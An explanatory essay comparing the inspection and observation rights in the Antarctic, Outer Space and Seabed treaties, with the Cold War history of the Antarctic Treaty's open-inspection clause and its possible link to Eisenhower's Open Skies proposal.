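# Inspection and observation rights in the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties

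## What does each treaty let a state inspect?

The Antarctic Treaty (1959), the Outer Space Treaty (1967) and the Seabed Treaty (1971) are Cold War arms control agreements. They restrict weapons in the Antarctic, in outer space and on the Moon, and on the ocean floor, where hardly anyone lived and the rival powers had few or no weapons in place. Each treaty lets its members check on one another in some way, but only the Antarctic Treaty gives a right to inspect without notice. A state that wants to visit another state's station on the Moon must announce the visit beforehand. A state with doubts about an object on the seabed may observe it from outside, but nearly always needs the owner's agreement to go further.

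In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping a treaty. States can do some of this remotely through national technical means, which are their own sensors, such as satellites and underwater microphones. A government can use these to observe a rival without asking permission. On-site inspection is verification by people who enter the place. A satellite can photograph the roof of a hut in clear weather, but someone has to go inside to learn whether the crates there hold seismometers or artillery shells. Inspectors need the host's permission to enter, given either for a single visit or for all visits in a treaty.

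### What an inspector would look for

The Antarctic Treaty applies to everything south of 60° South and reserves the area for peaceful purposes. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the main prohibitions: military bases and fortifications, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Soldiers may still work there in support of science, according to *Antarctic Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Their presence at a station therefore does not by itself prove a violation, and an inspector has to judge what the people and the equipment are for.

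The Outer Space Treaty restricts military activity more tightly on celestial bodies than in orbit. Article IV (United Nations, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, 1967) forbids parties to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it also bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and tests of any weapon. Article IV therefore doesn't prohibit a conventional gun on a satellite, but it does prohibit test-firing one on the Moon. As in Antarctica, military personnel may take part in peaceful work.

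The Seabed Treaty has the narrowest ban. Article I, as reprinted in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), prohibits parties from fixing or placing weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. It also prohibits structures "specifically designed" to store, test or use such weapons. The treaty does not ban conventional arms, listening devices or submarines that carry nuclear missiles through the water above, since it covers only weapons and structures on or under the seabed. Legality depends more on an object's contents, and less on its purpose, than it does in Antarctica. A sealed cylinder at a depth of 3,000 metres is legal or illegal depending on what it holds or was designed to hold.

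### The words that create each right

The *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967*, a British statute, reproduces Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty in full. The article's stated purpose is to promote the treaty's objectives and "ensure the observance" of its provisions. It lets each Consultative Party, meaning a state with a vote in the treaty's meetings, name observers from among its own nationals to carry out inspections on its behalf. The state must give the other Consultative Parties the observers' names and tell them when an appointment ends. Article VII requires no other notice from an inspecting state, so it need not tell the other governments when or where its observers will inspect.

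The Antarctic Treaty gives each observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". All stations, installations and equipment are open to inspection at all times, as are ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload cargo or people. The treaty also permits aerial observation at any time over any area, and states need not use their named observers for it. Inspecting states often send a courtesy notice before they arrive, though the treaty does not require one.

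Article VII also requires every party to tell the others in advance about its expeditions to Antarctica, the stations its nationals occupy there, and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. Inspectors can compare what they find with these declarations. If they find undeclared soldiers, the failure to declare them is a breach regardless of what the soldiers are doing.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty repeats much of the Antarctic list, with space vehicles in place of ships and aircraft. Everything on its list "shall be open to representatives of other States Parties" anywhere on the Moon or another celestial body. Access is reciprocal, so a state may visit others only if it lets them visit in return. Visitors must give "reasonable advance notice of a projected visit" so that the two sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disturbing normal operations at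 the facility.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty is worded more softly than Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty. It refers to a "visit" rather than an "inspection", omits the phrase "at any time", and does not mention ensuring that the treaty is observed. Lawyers disagree about how much notice is reasonable and whether a host may turn a visitor away. Article XII is more generous in one respect, because it gives the right to every party and not just to a voting group. It also makes no exception for private property. Under Article VI, a state is responsible for what its companies do in space and must supervise them continuously, so a commercial base on the Moon would be as open to visitors as a government one.

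Article III of the Seabed Treaty instead gives each party the right "to verify through observations" other parties' activities on the seabed beyond the twelve-mile zone, provided the observation does not interfere with them. A state may use its own means, get help from another party or go through procedures within the United Nations. A naval power's own means would include ships, submersibles and national technical means. If consultation fails to settle reasonable doubts, the states concerned may then agree on further steps, including physical inspection.

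| | Antarctic Treaty, Article VII | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Seabed Treaty, Article III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Consultative Parties, through observers of their own nationality | Any party that offers the same access in return | Any party, alone or with help |
| At what | All areas, stations, installations and equipment; ships and aircraft where they load or unload | Stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Other parties' activities on and under the seabed beyond twelve miles |
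| With what notice | None for the inspection itself; observers' names go to the other Consultative Parties | Reasonable advance notice | None for observation |
| Is entry allowed? | Yes | Yes, after notice; the host's power to refuse is in dispute | Only by agreement, unless nobody can identify the owner |
| Who pays | No rule | No rule | No rule, though states may share the work |
| Who receives the findings | No rule | No rule | All parties, but only after agreed further procedures |
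| What follows a suspicion | Negotiation, arbitration, or the International Court of Justice if all sides consent | No procedure for suspected weapons | Consultation, notice to all parties, agreed further checks, then the Security Council |

The row on payment is nearly empty because none of these articles creates a budget or a staff of inspectors. In practice, the government that wants to inspect pays for it. The Antarctic Treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires, but NTI notes that no administrative body oversees how states carry out the treaty.

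Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty also does not require a state to tell anyone what its observers saw, but states do bring reports to the annual consultative meeting. In a communiqué from the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, the parties welcomed an American report on inspections that January, which included visits to Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2026).

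Although the Seabed Treaty gives the weakest access of the three, it has the most detailed procedure for handling a suspicion, as the last row shows. The closest equivalent in the Outer Space Treaty is Article IX, which lets a party request consultation when it has reason to believe that another's planned activity would cause harmful interference with peaceful exploration. A government that suspected a hidden warhead could try to use this provision, but the wording fits that case badly because it protects one mission from disruption by another.

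### Who holds these rights now

Of the Antarctic Treaty's 58 parties, only 29 are Consultative Parties. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) describes how states gain that status. The twelve original signatories have it automatically, and seventeen more states have earned it since. An applicant must carry out substantial scientific research in Antarctica, for which the treaty gives a station or an expedition as examples. It must also have joined the Environmental Protocol, the 1991 agreement that added environmental duties to the treaty. The application fails if any existing Consultative Party objects.

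That final condition has become the hard one. Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied at Hiroshima and all three failed, Canada and Türkiye despite strong support. Ferrada attributes the deadlock in part to politics that have little to do with science: Belarus's backing for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is itself a Consultative Party, and a tendency since 2022 for the Belarusian and Canadian requests to become entangled. The dispute is about votes, but the right to inspect comes with the vote. Half of the treaty's members must therefore open any station they build to observers and cannot send observers of their own, and a single objection is enough to keep an applicant in that position. (The summary by NTI credits any party with the right to name observers. The wording of Article VII is narrower.)

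The Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, lists Latvia as joining that May and Malaysia in October, which brings the total to 118. Any party may ask to visit a station on the Moon, but visits are subject to reciprocity, and a state with nothing there cannot offer a visit in return.

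The same Dutch database, under *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons*, lists 90 current parties to the Seabed Treaty, though some other tallies run to 94. The newest is Montenegro, which succeeded to the treaty in 2006. Four nuclear-armed states, France, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, are not on the list and have not accepted the ban. Article III covers only the activities of "other States Parties", so it gives nobody a right to check on these four.

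Non-members are a potential problem in Antarctica too. NTI reports that in February 2024 the commander of Iran's regular navy announced plans for scientific and military projects on the continent. Iran has never joined the treaty, so Article VII would not require it to admit observers to any base it built.

### What the texts leave out

Even between parties, the Antarctic Treaty opens ships and aircraft to inspection only where they discharge or take on cargo or people. An observer may board a supply vessel while it unloads at the ice edge, but the provision does not cover the same vessel under way a hundred miles offshore, or a submarine that never lands anyone. Aerial observation partly fills this gap. A party may fly over any area and photograph what is on the surface, but it cannot see inside a ship's hold from the air.

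A second limit is on what observers may do once inside. Article VII gives them access to places and physical things, but it contains no wording on interviewing staff, taking samples, or copying records and data. One could argue that complete freedom of access would mean little if a host could withhold its records. That is probably the better reading, since the clause is meant to ensure observance of the treaty, but an uncooperative host could still dispute it. Data that a station has already sent home are no longer in Antarctica, where the right of access applies.

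The gap in the Outer Space Treaty is much larger. Article XII covers only what is on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so states have no right to inspect objects in orbit for the nuclear weapons the treaty bans there. When the treaty was drafted, both superpowers were already using orbit, but nobody had yet walked on the Moon. The treaty also gives states no right to examine a payload on the launch pad. Article X deals with observing the flight of space objects, but it only obliges a state to consider requests on an equal basis, and the states involved agree on the conditions between themselves. To check compliance with the orbital ban, a government has to rely on its own sensors or on what others choose to share.

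On the Moon, a state may have somewhat more freedom to inspect than Article XII alone suggests. Article I provides for "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". On its face, this would let a state drive a rover up to another's installation and study the outside without invoking the visiting right, as long as it showed due regard for others' activities under Article IX. To see the inside, it would still have to give notice and visit under Article XII.

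The Seabed Treaty's ban covers parts of the seabed where the treaty gives no right to observe. Within the twelve-mile zone, the coastal state is exempt from the ban, but foreign states are bound by it except beneath the coastal state's own territorial waters. If a country claims only three miles of territorial water, other parties may not place a nuclear weapon on the seabed between mile three and mile twelve, but the right to observe in Article III starts only beyond mile twelve.

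Farther from shore, a state may observe a structure, but Article III of the Seabed Treaty gives it no automatic right to board, lift or cut into anything. If the owner of a suspicious structure consults but does not agree to an inspection, the doubting state can take the matter to the Security Council, but doing so gives it no right of entry. The only exception is when observation and inquiries among the parties fail to establish who is responsible for a structure. The inquiring state may then inspect it, after inviting the other parties in the region to take part.

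## Why did Moscow and Washington accept open inspection in Antarctica?

When the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, it agreed to let American observers enter any Soviet station in Antarctica at any time. It was refusing this kind of inspection at home. It had turned down President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, under which each superpower would have photographed the other from the air, and at the test-ban talks in Geneva its negotiators were resisting American demands for inspectors on Soviet soil.

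American records explain fairly well why Washington wanted open inspection. Moscow's reasons for agreeing are harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from American officials, who were either guessing at Soviet motives or writing down what Soviet diplomats had told them.

### The American case for letting the Soviets in

The inspection clause grew out of an argument within the American government about Soviet stations. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. By February 1958 the Soviets had five bases there and were setting up a sixth, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958). The agency expected them to stay after the IGY. Apart from the possible military value of the scientific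 data, it had no evidence of Soviet military interest in the continent, and it thought missile tests or submarine bases unlikely.

In October 1959 the New York Times warned that the Soviets might turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania" with launching pads aimed at the southern hemisphere. The historian Peter Beck quotes this warning and points out that the range of the missiles and the difficulty of working in Antarctica made it far-fetched. Beck argues in *Fifty years on* that governments had little wish to put weapons in Antarctica themselves and mainly wanted to deny an advantage to the rival bloc. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles similarly saw no immediate threat, but was concerned about what might happen over the next twenty years or more.

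The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to exclude the Soviet Union from any joint administration of Antarctica and to claim territory for the United States as soon as possible. Dulles told the National Security Council in 1958 that he had at first agreed, but had since concluded that nobody could push the Soviets out without force. When Eisenhower put this point to Admiral Arleigh Burke, who was speaking for the Chiefs, Burke replied that he doubted bases in the Antarctic were practicable. His reply somewhat weakened his own case, because the Soviets could do little military harm on a continent unfit for bases.

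Burke's stronger objection, which he had raised at a meeting in January 1958, was that the United States kept its agreements and the Soviets did not. Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, answered that Americans would have a better chance to observe the Soviets under an international arrangement than without one, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). His argument did not require anyone to trust Moscow, because the Soviet stations would be there with or without a treaty, and without one Americans had no right to enter them.

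Donald Quarles, the acting Secretary of Defense, accepted that the United States would have to work with the Soviets, but he urged the Council not to seek any agreement it could not enforce. He warned that enforcement would be expensive and that the United States would bear most of the cost. He also doubted that Moscow would accept the American terms. Eisenhower expected "a very tough inspection problem" once an agreement was in place.

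Eisenhower nevertheless sided with the State Department. The reasoning, which *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) quotes from the American records, was that the Russians were already in Antarctica and would not leave if they were excluded. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries in the Antarctic programme to negotiate a treaty. He made the public case on scientific grounds, saying in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* that the aim was to continue the cooperation of the IGY after it ended.

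For the treaty conference that opened in Washington in October 1959, the U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* told the American delegation to accept a treaty only if it gave the United States an effective right to inspect all activities in Antarctica. The delegation was also to give strong support to compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice, but could give way on it. The treaty was in line with these priorities, since it gives observers free access but allows recourse to the Court only if all sides consent. Washington cared more about inspecting Soviet stations than about being able to take disputes over them to the Court. It also wanted its own nationals to carry out inspections, a preference strengthened by its experience with neutral inspectors after the Korean War.

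### How the Soviet delegation came to agree

On 11 November 1958, at the 26th secret preparatory meeting, the United States put forward draft articles, one of which provided for observers to ensure that Antarctica was used peacefully.

The first sign of the Soviet attitude came in January 1959, when Moscow declined an invitation to exchange observers with the American Antarctic expedition, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *United States Proposal*. Moscow had earlier indicated tentative approval, and most of the other countries had accepted. Nobody outside the Soviet government seems to have known why it refused. The refusal was not a rejection of the draft clause, because the exchange was meant to help scientists coordinate their work, not to check compliance. But it made it look unlikely that Moscow would welcome inspectors.

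On 28 April Daniels met Yuri Filippov, the first secretary at the Soviet embassy, and they agreed that both sides might accept removing any limit on the number of observers. It isn't clear which government had wanted a limit, but removing it would make the clause more intrusive, and Filippov was willing to consider that.

Two weeks later the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch and went through the main points of the treaty with him. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (Daniels, 1959) records that Menshikov brought up the article on observers himself and said he did not foresee any major difficulty with it. When Daniels told him that the treaty should allow military personnel to carry out inspections, Menshikov showed no sign of disagreeing, although this meant that American officers might one day inspect Soviet stations. After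 two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still differed only on which other countries could join the treaty later and how to settle disputes.

The superpowers had therefore more or less agreed on inspection by the middle of May 1959, five months before the conference. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not visit the United States until September, so his visit cannot explain the position Soviet diplomats took in May, though it may well have made the conference easier. Vasili Kuznetsov, who led the Soviet delegation, later credited the success of the conference to "favourable conditions", among which Beck lists Khrushchev's visit, the cooperation of the IGY and progress in the Geneva talks.

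At the conference, the Soviet delegation used inspection as an argument for a stricter treaty. Australia and Argentina had proposed letting states set off non-military nuclear explosions in Antarctica if they first gave notice and consulted the other parties. The Soviets wanted a complete ban, which the final treaty included. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that the Soviets said on 3 November that the exception would undermine the commitment to peaceful use and complicate inspection. The argument is a good one, because under a complete ban any preparations for a nuclear explosion that an observer finds are evidence of a violation. If the exception had been allowed, the host could have replied that the device was for digging a harbour, and the observer would have had to judge its purpose.

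None of this explains why Moscow was willing to be inspected. The CIA's estimate, written fifteen months before the lunch with Menshikov, is the fullest contemporary guess at what the Soviets wanted from a treaty. The CIA predicted that they would insist on unhampered access to Antarctica and refuse anything less than equal status there. It also expected them to weigh the matter against wider relations with the West, and perhaps to avoid looking unreasonable for fear of harming more important negotiations.

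*The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950) shows that Moscow had already demanded equal status in June 1950, when it wrote to seven governments to claim a part in any settlement of the Antarctic question. Article VII suited that demand because it gave Soviets the same rights over American stations as it gave Americans over Soviet ones. The United States had the larger programme, and its military ran much of it. Beck notes that the Soviet side had voiced fears that "western imperialists" threatened peace in Antarctica. If those fears were sincere, Moscow also had something to learn from inspection.

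The Soviet Union also had little to lose. If the CIA was right about the lack of military activity, the Soviets had little to hide at their Antarctic stations. They had made no territorial claim in Antarctica, so foreign observers would not be entering land that Moscow regarded as its own. Moscow could open a station there without conceding anything about inspection of its missile bases in Kazakhstan.

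I find this account plausible, but it rests on inference.

The evidence consists of American predictions, American notes of conversations and a few public Soviet statements. Even the preparatory meetings are known largely from the American side. Beck (1985) found new details of the first 26 meetings in the personal papers of Admiral Dufek, a US Defense Department officer. These sources do not show what Soviet leaders said to one another, whether their military objected, or whether anyone in Moscow worried about setting a precedent.

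The U.S. State Department's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty* describes Soviet diplomats as friendly and cooperative, but notes that they had so far avoided mentioning the inspection provisions. They may have seen inspection as a concession they preferred not to advertise, or they may have had no plans to use it.

### How freezing the claims made free access possible

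Agreement between the superpowers was not enough, because seven other countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. A state normally decides who may enter its territory, but the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and would not ask the claimants for permission.

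Muntean describes a 1934 exchange that shows the trouble this could cause. The British ambassador complained that American expeditions in an area claimed by Britain and New Zealand had set up a post office, used a radio without a licence and flown without permission. Washington ignored the complaints and reserved its rights. Britain worried that letting such acts pass would weaken its claim, while the United States worried that applying for a licence would amount to recognising one.

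Territorial claims would also have complicated inspection. In early 1958, all the Soviet stations were in the sector claimed by Australia. An American observer who asked Canberra for permission to visit one would have implied that Australia owned the land. If the observer went without asking and Australia did nothing, other governments could have cited this as evidence that Australia did not control the area.

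Article IV of the treaty prevents inspections from affecting territorial claims. A state that signs does not give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can create, support or undermine a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. An American observer can therefore enter a Soviet station in the Australian sector without asking Australia, and the visit does not weaken Australia's claim. Australia can also send its own observers to the station, but it cannot later present their visits as proof that it governs the area.

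France nearly upset this arrangement on 16 October 1959, the day after the conference opened, by proposing a version of Article IV without paragraph 1(c), which protects states that do not recognise claims. Without that paragraph, a claimant could have argued that the United States had accepted its sovereignty by signing, and that American observers were there with its permission. The American delegation replied that the paragraph was essential, and it stayed in the treaty. *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* (Phleger, 1959) reports that the delegation was willing to protect the claimants' rights and expected the same protection for states that rejected their claims.

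The claimants could no longer insist that foreign observers ask their permission, but they kept their claims and gained protection against new ones. That protection mattered because the Joint Chiefs had wanted the United States to claim both the unclaimed sector and areas inside other countries' sectors. Australia could not evict the Soviets, but it could now send observers into their stations to look for the military bases it feared.

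John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought "fear of chaos" over territorial claims was one of the main reasons for the treaty. Beck quotes his view that the parties gained little from the treaty but all stood to lose something without it.

### Why observers answer only to their own courts

Article IV did not settle who could arrest an observer. For example, the commander of an Argentine station on the Antarctic Peninsula, which Argentina and Britain both claim, might accuse a visiting British observer of damaging equipment. Each government would regard this as an offence on its own soil, and would appear to be giving way on sovereignty if it let the other's courts try the case.

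Under Article VIII, observers who are in Antarctica to carry out their functions are subject only to the jurisdiction of the state whose nationals they are. A British observer inspecting a station would therefore answer to British courts, wherever the station was. The same rule covers scientists on exchange between expeditions and the staff who accompany either group. The article expressly preserves each government's position on jurisdiction over everyone else in Antarctica.

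The rule also protects inspections, because without it a host could detain an observer for trespassing or for photographing a radio mast. The drawback is that a host with a genuine complaint must rely on the observer's own government to act on it. In a dispute over jurisdiction, the treaty requires the states concerned to consult immediately to seek a solution, but it does not specify what happens if they fail.

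### The argument in the Senate

The treaty still needed the consent of the US Senate, where critics in 1960 raised much the same objections as the Joint Chiefs had two years earlier. They argued that the United States was giving up the chance to claim land that Americans had explored, and that the treaty gave the Soviet Union a recognised place on the continent. Supporters could answer the objection about the Soviet Union as Eisenhower had, that the Soviets were already there. The objection about claims was harder to dismiss, because Article IV preserved whatever basis for a claim the United States already had but barred it from making one while the treaty was in force.

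As a further reason to support the treaty, Phleger testified to the senators that its inspection clause would give the United States practical experience, which would be useful while Washington was pressing for inspection in other arms control talks.

This argument was reasonable, but it does not seem to have been the original motive. The historian Ryan Musto, in articles for *Diplomatic History* (2018) and *Polar Record* (2019), found that Washington at first treated Antarctica as an isolated case. The objectives that Eisenhower approved in 1958, as Muntean quotes them, include preventing military use of Antarctica but not gaining experience of inspection. Burke saw a precedent as a danger, warning that year that the Soviets might propose the same arrangement for other parts of the world and win a propaganda victory. The hope of a useful precedent probably became more important once the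 negotiators had a treaty to defend.

The United States ratified the treaty on 18 August 1960, and it came into force on 23 June 1961, after all twelve signatories had ratified it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Relations between the superpowers had meanwhile deteriorated badly, and in May 1960 the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Beck thinks it fortunate that the negotiators had finished about five months earlier, though the incident did not stop either government from ratifying.

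Washington then had to prepare for inspections of its own ships and stations. Navy ships that observers might board in Antarctica began to carry only code equipment that foreigners could see without compromising American secrets, or with only compromises the Navy could eliminate. Owen told the government's new arms control agency in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica* that one ship's crew had asked what to do with its other classified papers and books.

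## Where did the right to observe from the air come from?

The right to observe Antarctica from the air clearly resembles the Open Skies proposal, which the Soviet Union rejected four years before the Antarctic Treaty, but it is much harder to show that the right came from the proposal.

### What Eisenhower offered at Geneva

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva in July 1955. On 21 July Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that the two superpowers give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments. Each would then let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. He wanted to make a massive surprise attack harder to prepare.

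*Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) traces the idea of aerial observation to a panel of experts who met at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. The panel believed that the United States was ahead in most areas of military capability but might lose its lead within five years. It wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow was not, Washington could begin a large military programme to stay ahead. Secretary of State Dulles hesitated, then accepted a plan that promised "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States.

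The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, replied that his government would study the offer. But at the buffet after the session, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the plan was impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He asked Eisenhower to accept a Soviet plan for inspectors on the ground instead. Eisenhower offered to accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets would accept his, and Khrushchev left without answering. In his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, Eisenhower wrote that Khrushchev called Open Skies "a bald espionage plot".

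Khrushchev had a point, because equal rights to observe would have given the United States more new information than the Soviet Union. Soviet officials in Washington could already learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers, published budgets and debates in Congress. Americans had no such sources on Soviet forces, and Boulden writes that one purpose of the proposal was to overcome this secrecy. Photographs that reassured Washington about a surprise attack would also have shown where to find targets for its bombers. If the Quantico panel was right about the American lead, secrecy was also hiding Soviet weakness.

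Eisenhower seems to have expected a refusal. The chapter on his diplomacy in *Science Diplomacy* (Berkman, Lang and colleagues, 2011) quotes a later interview in which he said "we knew the Soviets wouldn't accept it". But he pressed Khrushchev to take up the offer and told his own officials to keep pushing it, which suggests it was sincere. Some Americans worried that Moscow might accept. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights. Dulles replied that the plan might need relatively few aircraft.

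In August 1955 the United States gave a United Nations subcommittee a more detailed plan. Each country would use its own aircraft and cameras, with a representative of the country being inspected on board every flight. The plan also included observers on the ground, an idea borrowed from the Soviet proposal. Bulganin objected that it contained no arms reductions and left out American bases in other countries. He also argued that both superpowers were so large that they could hide anything from aerial photography. This last objection fits badly with Khrushchev's complaint about espionage, because aerial photography would be of little use to spies if countries could hide anything from it.

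The General Assembly backed the proposal by 56 votes to 7 in December. Bulganin turned it down again in February 1956, according to an American chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The United States then suggested a trial in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles containing a few ordinary military units but no sensitive installations. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, again complained that the Americans were offering control without disarmament.

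### Did Open Skies lead to the Antarctic clause?

In his chapter on Eisenhower, Berkman says the inspection provisions of the Antarctic Treaty "built on the Open Skies concepts" of 1955. He cites no document to support this, so the case for a connection depends on what the two schemes have in common and on what American officials asked for in the years between them.

There is some continuity. Eisenhower was president throughout, and Western governments kept asking for flights after Moscow refused them. In May 1956 they insisted that any disarmament agreement include aerial reconnaissance from the start, according to ICAAD. The State Department's *Working Paper*, from its records for 1958 to 1960, still lists aerial and ground measures among the long-term goals of American disarmament policy. The American officials who negotiated over Antarctica worked for a government that regarded flights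 as a normal part of inspection.

At Geneva, Eisenhower wanted each side to declare its military establishments and then let the other take photographs to check the declaration. Article VII likewise pairs advance declarations with a right to check them.

The evidence does not include a paper in which a drafter of Article VII cites Open Skies as the model. The U.S. State Department position paper that made inspection a condition of an American signature does not mention aircraft. The Antarctica entries in the State Department's *Index* to the published diplomatic records cover inspection and whether to include airspace, but not Open Skies. An index is weak evidence, though, because a drafter could have mentioned Open Skies in a memorandum that the indexer filed under inspection.

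Musto found in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) that Washington at first treated Antarctica as an isolated case, which is some evidence against a deliberate revival of Open Skies. American officials probably did not start out looking for a place to try Open Skies, even though Antarctica had much in common with the trial area they had wanted in 1956.

The clause may also have a simpler explanation. Explorers had used aircraft in Antarctica for decades, and claimant states had objected to some of the flights, as Britain did in 1934. If the treaty had mentioned only access on the ground, a claimant could have argued that foreign aircraft still needed its permission to fly overhead. A separate paragraph on aerial observation removed that argument. I suspect habit and convenience explain the clause at least as well as any plan to bring back Open Skies, but the drafting papers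 could show otherwise.

### What the clause permits

Article VII(4) is a single sentence that lets Consultative Parties observe any area of Antarctica from the air at any time. It sets no limit on the number of flights and no rules about cameras, and it gives the host no right to put anyone on board. As with inspections on the ground, the observing state does not have to announce where it is going or share what it finds.

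The clause is brief and does not define observation, so a government could dispute whether an aircraft may record a station's radio signals as well as photograph its aerials. It also sets no minimum height for flying over a station where helicopters are working, so pilots have to settle that with the people on the ground, whatever their legal rights.

States wanted many more rules for flights over their own territory, as the Treaty on Open Skies shows. President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, and 24 countries from NATO and the former Soviet bloc signed the treaty in Helsinki in 1992. It came into force in January 2002. The treaty opens every member's whole territory to unarmed observation flights, and a host may restrict a flight for safety but not for national security.

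Each member has a quota of flights it must accept every year, and it may make no more flights than it accepts. The full quota for the United States was 42. An observing state must give 72 hours' notice before it arrives. In the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, this notice includes the planned point of entry, the arrival time and the state's preferred location for the pre-flight inspection. The host may insist on supplying the aircraft, which is known as the "taxi option".

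The treaty also limits members to certified sensors of types that all of them can buy. Images may show detail no finer than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any member can buy a copy of the pictures for the cost of reproduction, so a small country can learn from flights it could not have afforded. The Antarctic clause has no equivalent, and a Consultative Party without aircraft of its own learns from another party's flight only if that party chooses to share the results.

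These rules gave governments some control over what others learned about their armed forces, and for a time the system worked. Members made 67 flights in the first treaty year and 74 in 2004. But the rules also gave the United States and Russia more to argue about, and each accused the other of violations. The United States complained, among other things, that Russia limited flights in the parts of Georgia that Russia controlled. In September 2019 Russia also refused to let the United States and Canada observe a military exercise.

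The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia withdrew in December 2021. Russia objected to the American withdrawal and said the remaining members could not guarantee that they would keep information collected over its territory from the United States. The sharing of images, which had benefited small countries, had become a reason for Russia to leave. The treaty remains in force for 32 states, including Belarus and Ukraine, but none of them can use it to fly over Russia or the United States, the two countries Eisenhower had wanted to open to aerial observation in 1955. Russia and the United States still have the right to fly over each other's stations in Antarctica.

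### Two flights over empty stations

Australia has used the Antarctic Treaty's right of aerial observation at least twice in recent decades, both times over Russian stations. The first was Molodezhnaya, on the coast of Enderby Land, once the largest Soviet station on the continent. Tom Maggs, one of the inspectors, described the January 2010 flight in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections* (2010). Nobody was living at the station, and its ski-way, the snow runway for aircraft on skis, was unusable. So the inspectors put on safety harnesses and observed the station from the open rear ramp of a small turboprop as it made several low, slow passes.

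Snow covered much of the site, and Maggs wrote that it was difficult to reach firm conclusions about compliance with the treaty or the state of the environment. Australia gave Russia a full set of the photographs to help it plan future work there. According to the Australian Antarctic Division, Australian observers inspected Molodezhnaya on the ground in early 2020, the first such inspection since 1983.

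The second flight, in January 2011, was over Leningradskaya in East Antarctica. The Soviet Union opened this station in 1971 and ended year-round operations there in 1991. In both cases, then, Australia was checking on a largely disused site rather than trying to catch a host unprepared, although the clause would have allowed that.

Observation flights are rare, and nearly all inspectors visit stations on the ground. One reason is that flying in Antarctica is expensive whether or not the aircraft lands. The 2010 programme, which also included ground visits, covered more than 12,000 kilometres and depended on fuel and runways at several stations. A government that has paid to get that far will usually want its inspectors to land and go inside. Observation from the air makes most sense when landing is impossible, as at Molodezhnaya, or when a plane is passing a station anyway.

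Satellites have also taken over some of the work of aerial observation. A state may use them without relying on Article VII, and a government without its own can buy commercial images. Repeated images can reveal a new building or a longer runway without anyone travelling to Antarctica. Ordinary satellite cameras are of little use when cloud blocks the view or during the polar night, but radar satellites can work in both conditions. Observers in an aircraft can still fly below cloud, see a building from the side and return for a second pass.

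Drones could make close observation much cheaper. Article VII(4) does not require a crew, so a drone flight seems to count as aerial observation. An inspecting team could launch one from a ship to look at a hut beyond a crevasse field, or to circle a mast that a satellite can photograph only from above. But small drones have a short range and work poorly in cold and strong wind. Someone still has to bring them most of the way to the station, and they are a danger to other aircraft near a working airstrip.

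### The case for more flights

Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, recommend more aerial inspection, including the use of "new airborne technologies". Tony Press is a former director of the Australian Antarctic Division, and Jeffrey McGee is a specialist in Antarctic law. They point out that because travel is difficult and expensive, many stations are rarely inspected and some are never inspected. More observation from the air would let governments check more places more often. They also think it would help Consultative Parties that have few ships and aircraft.

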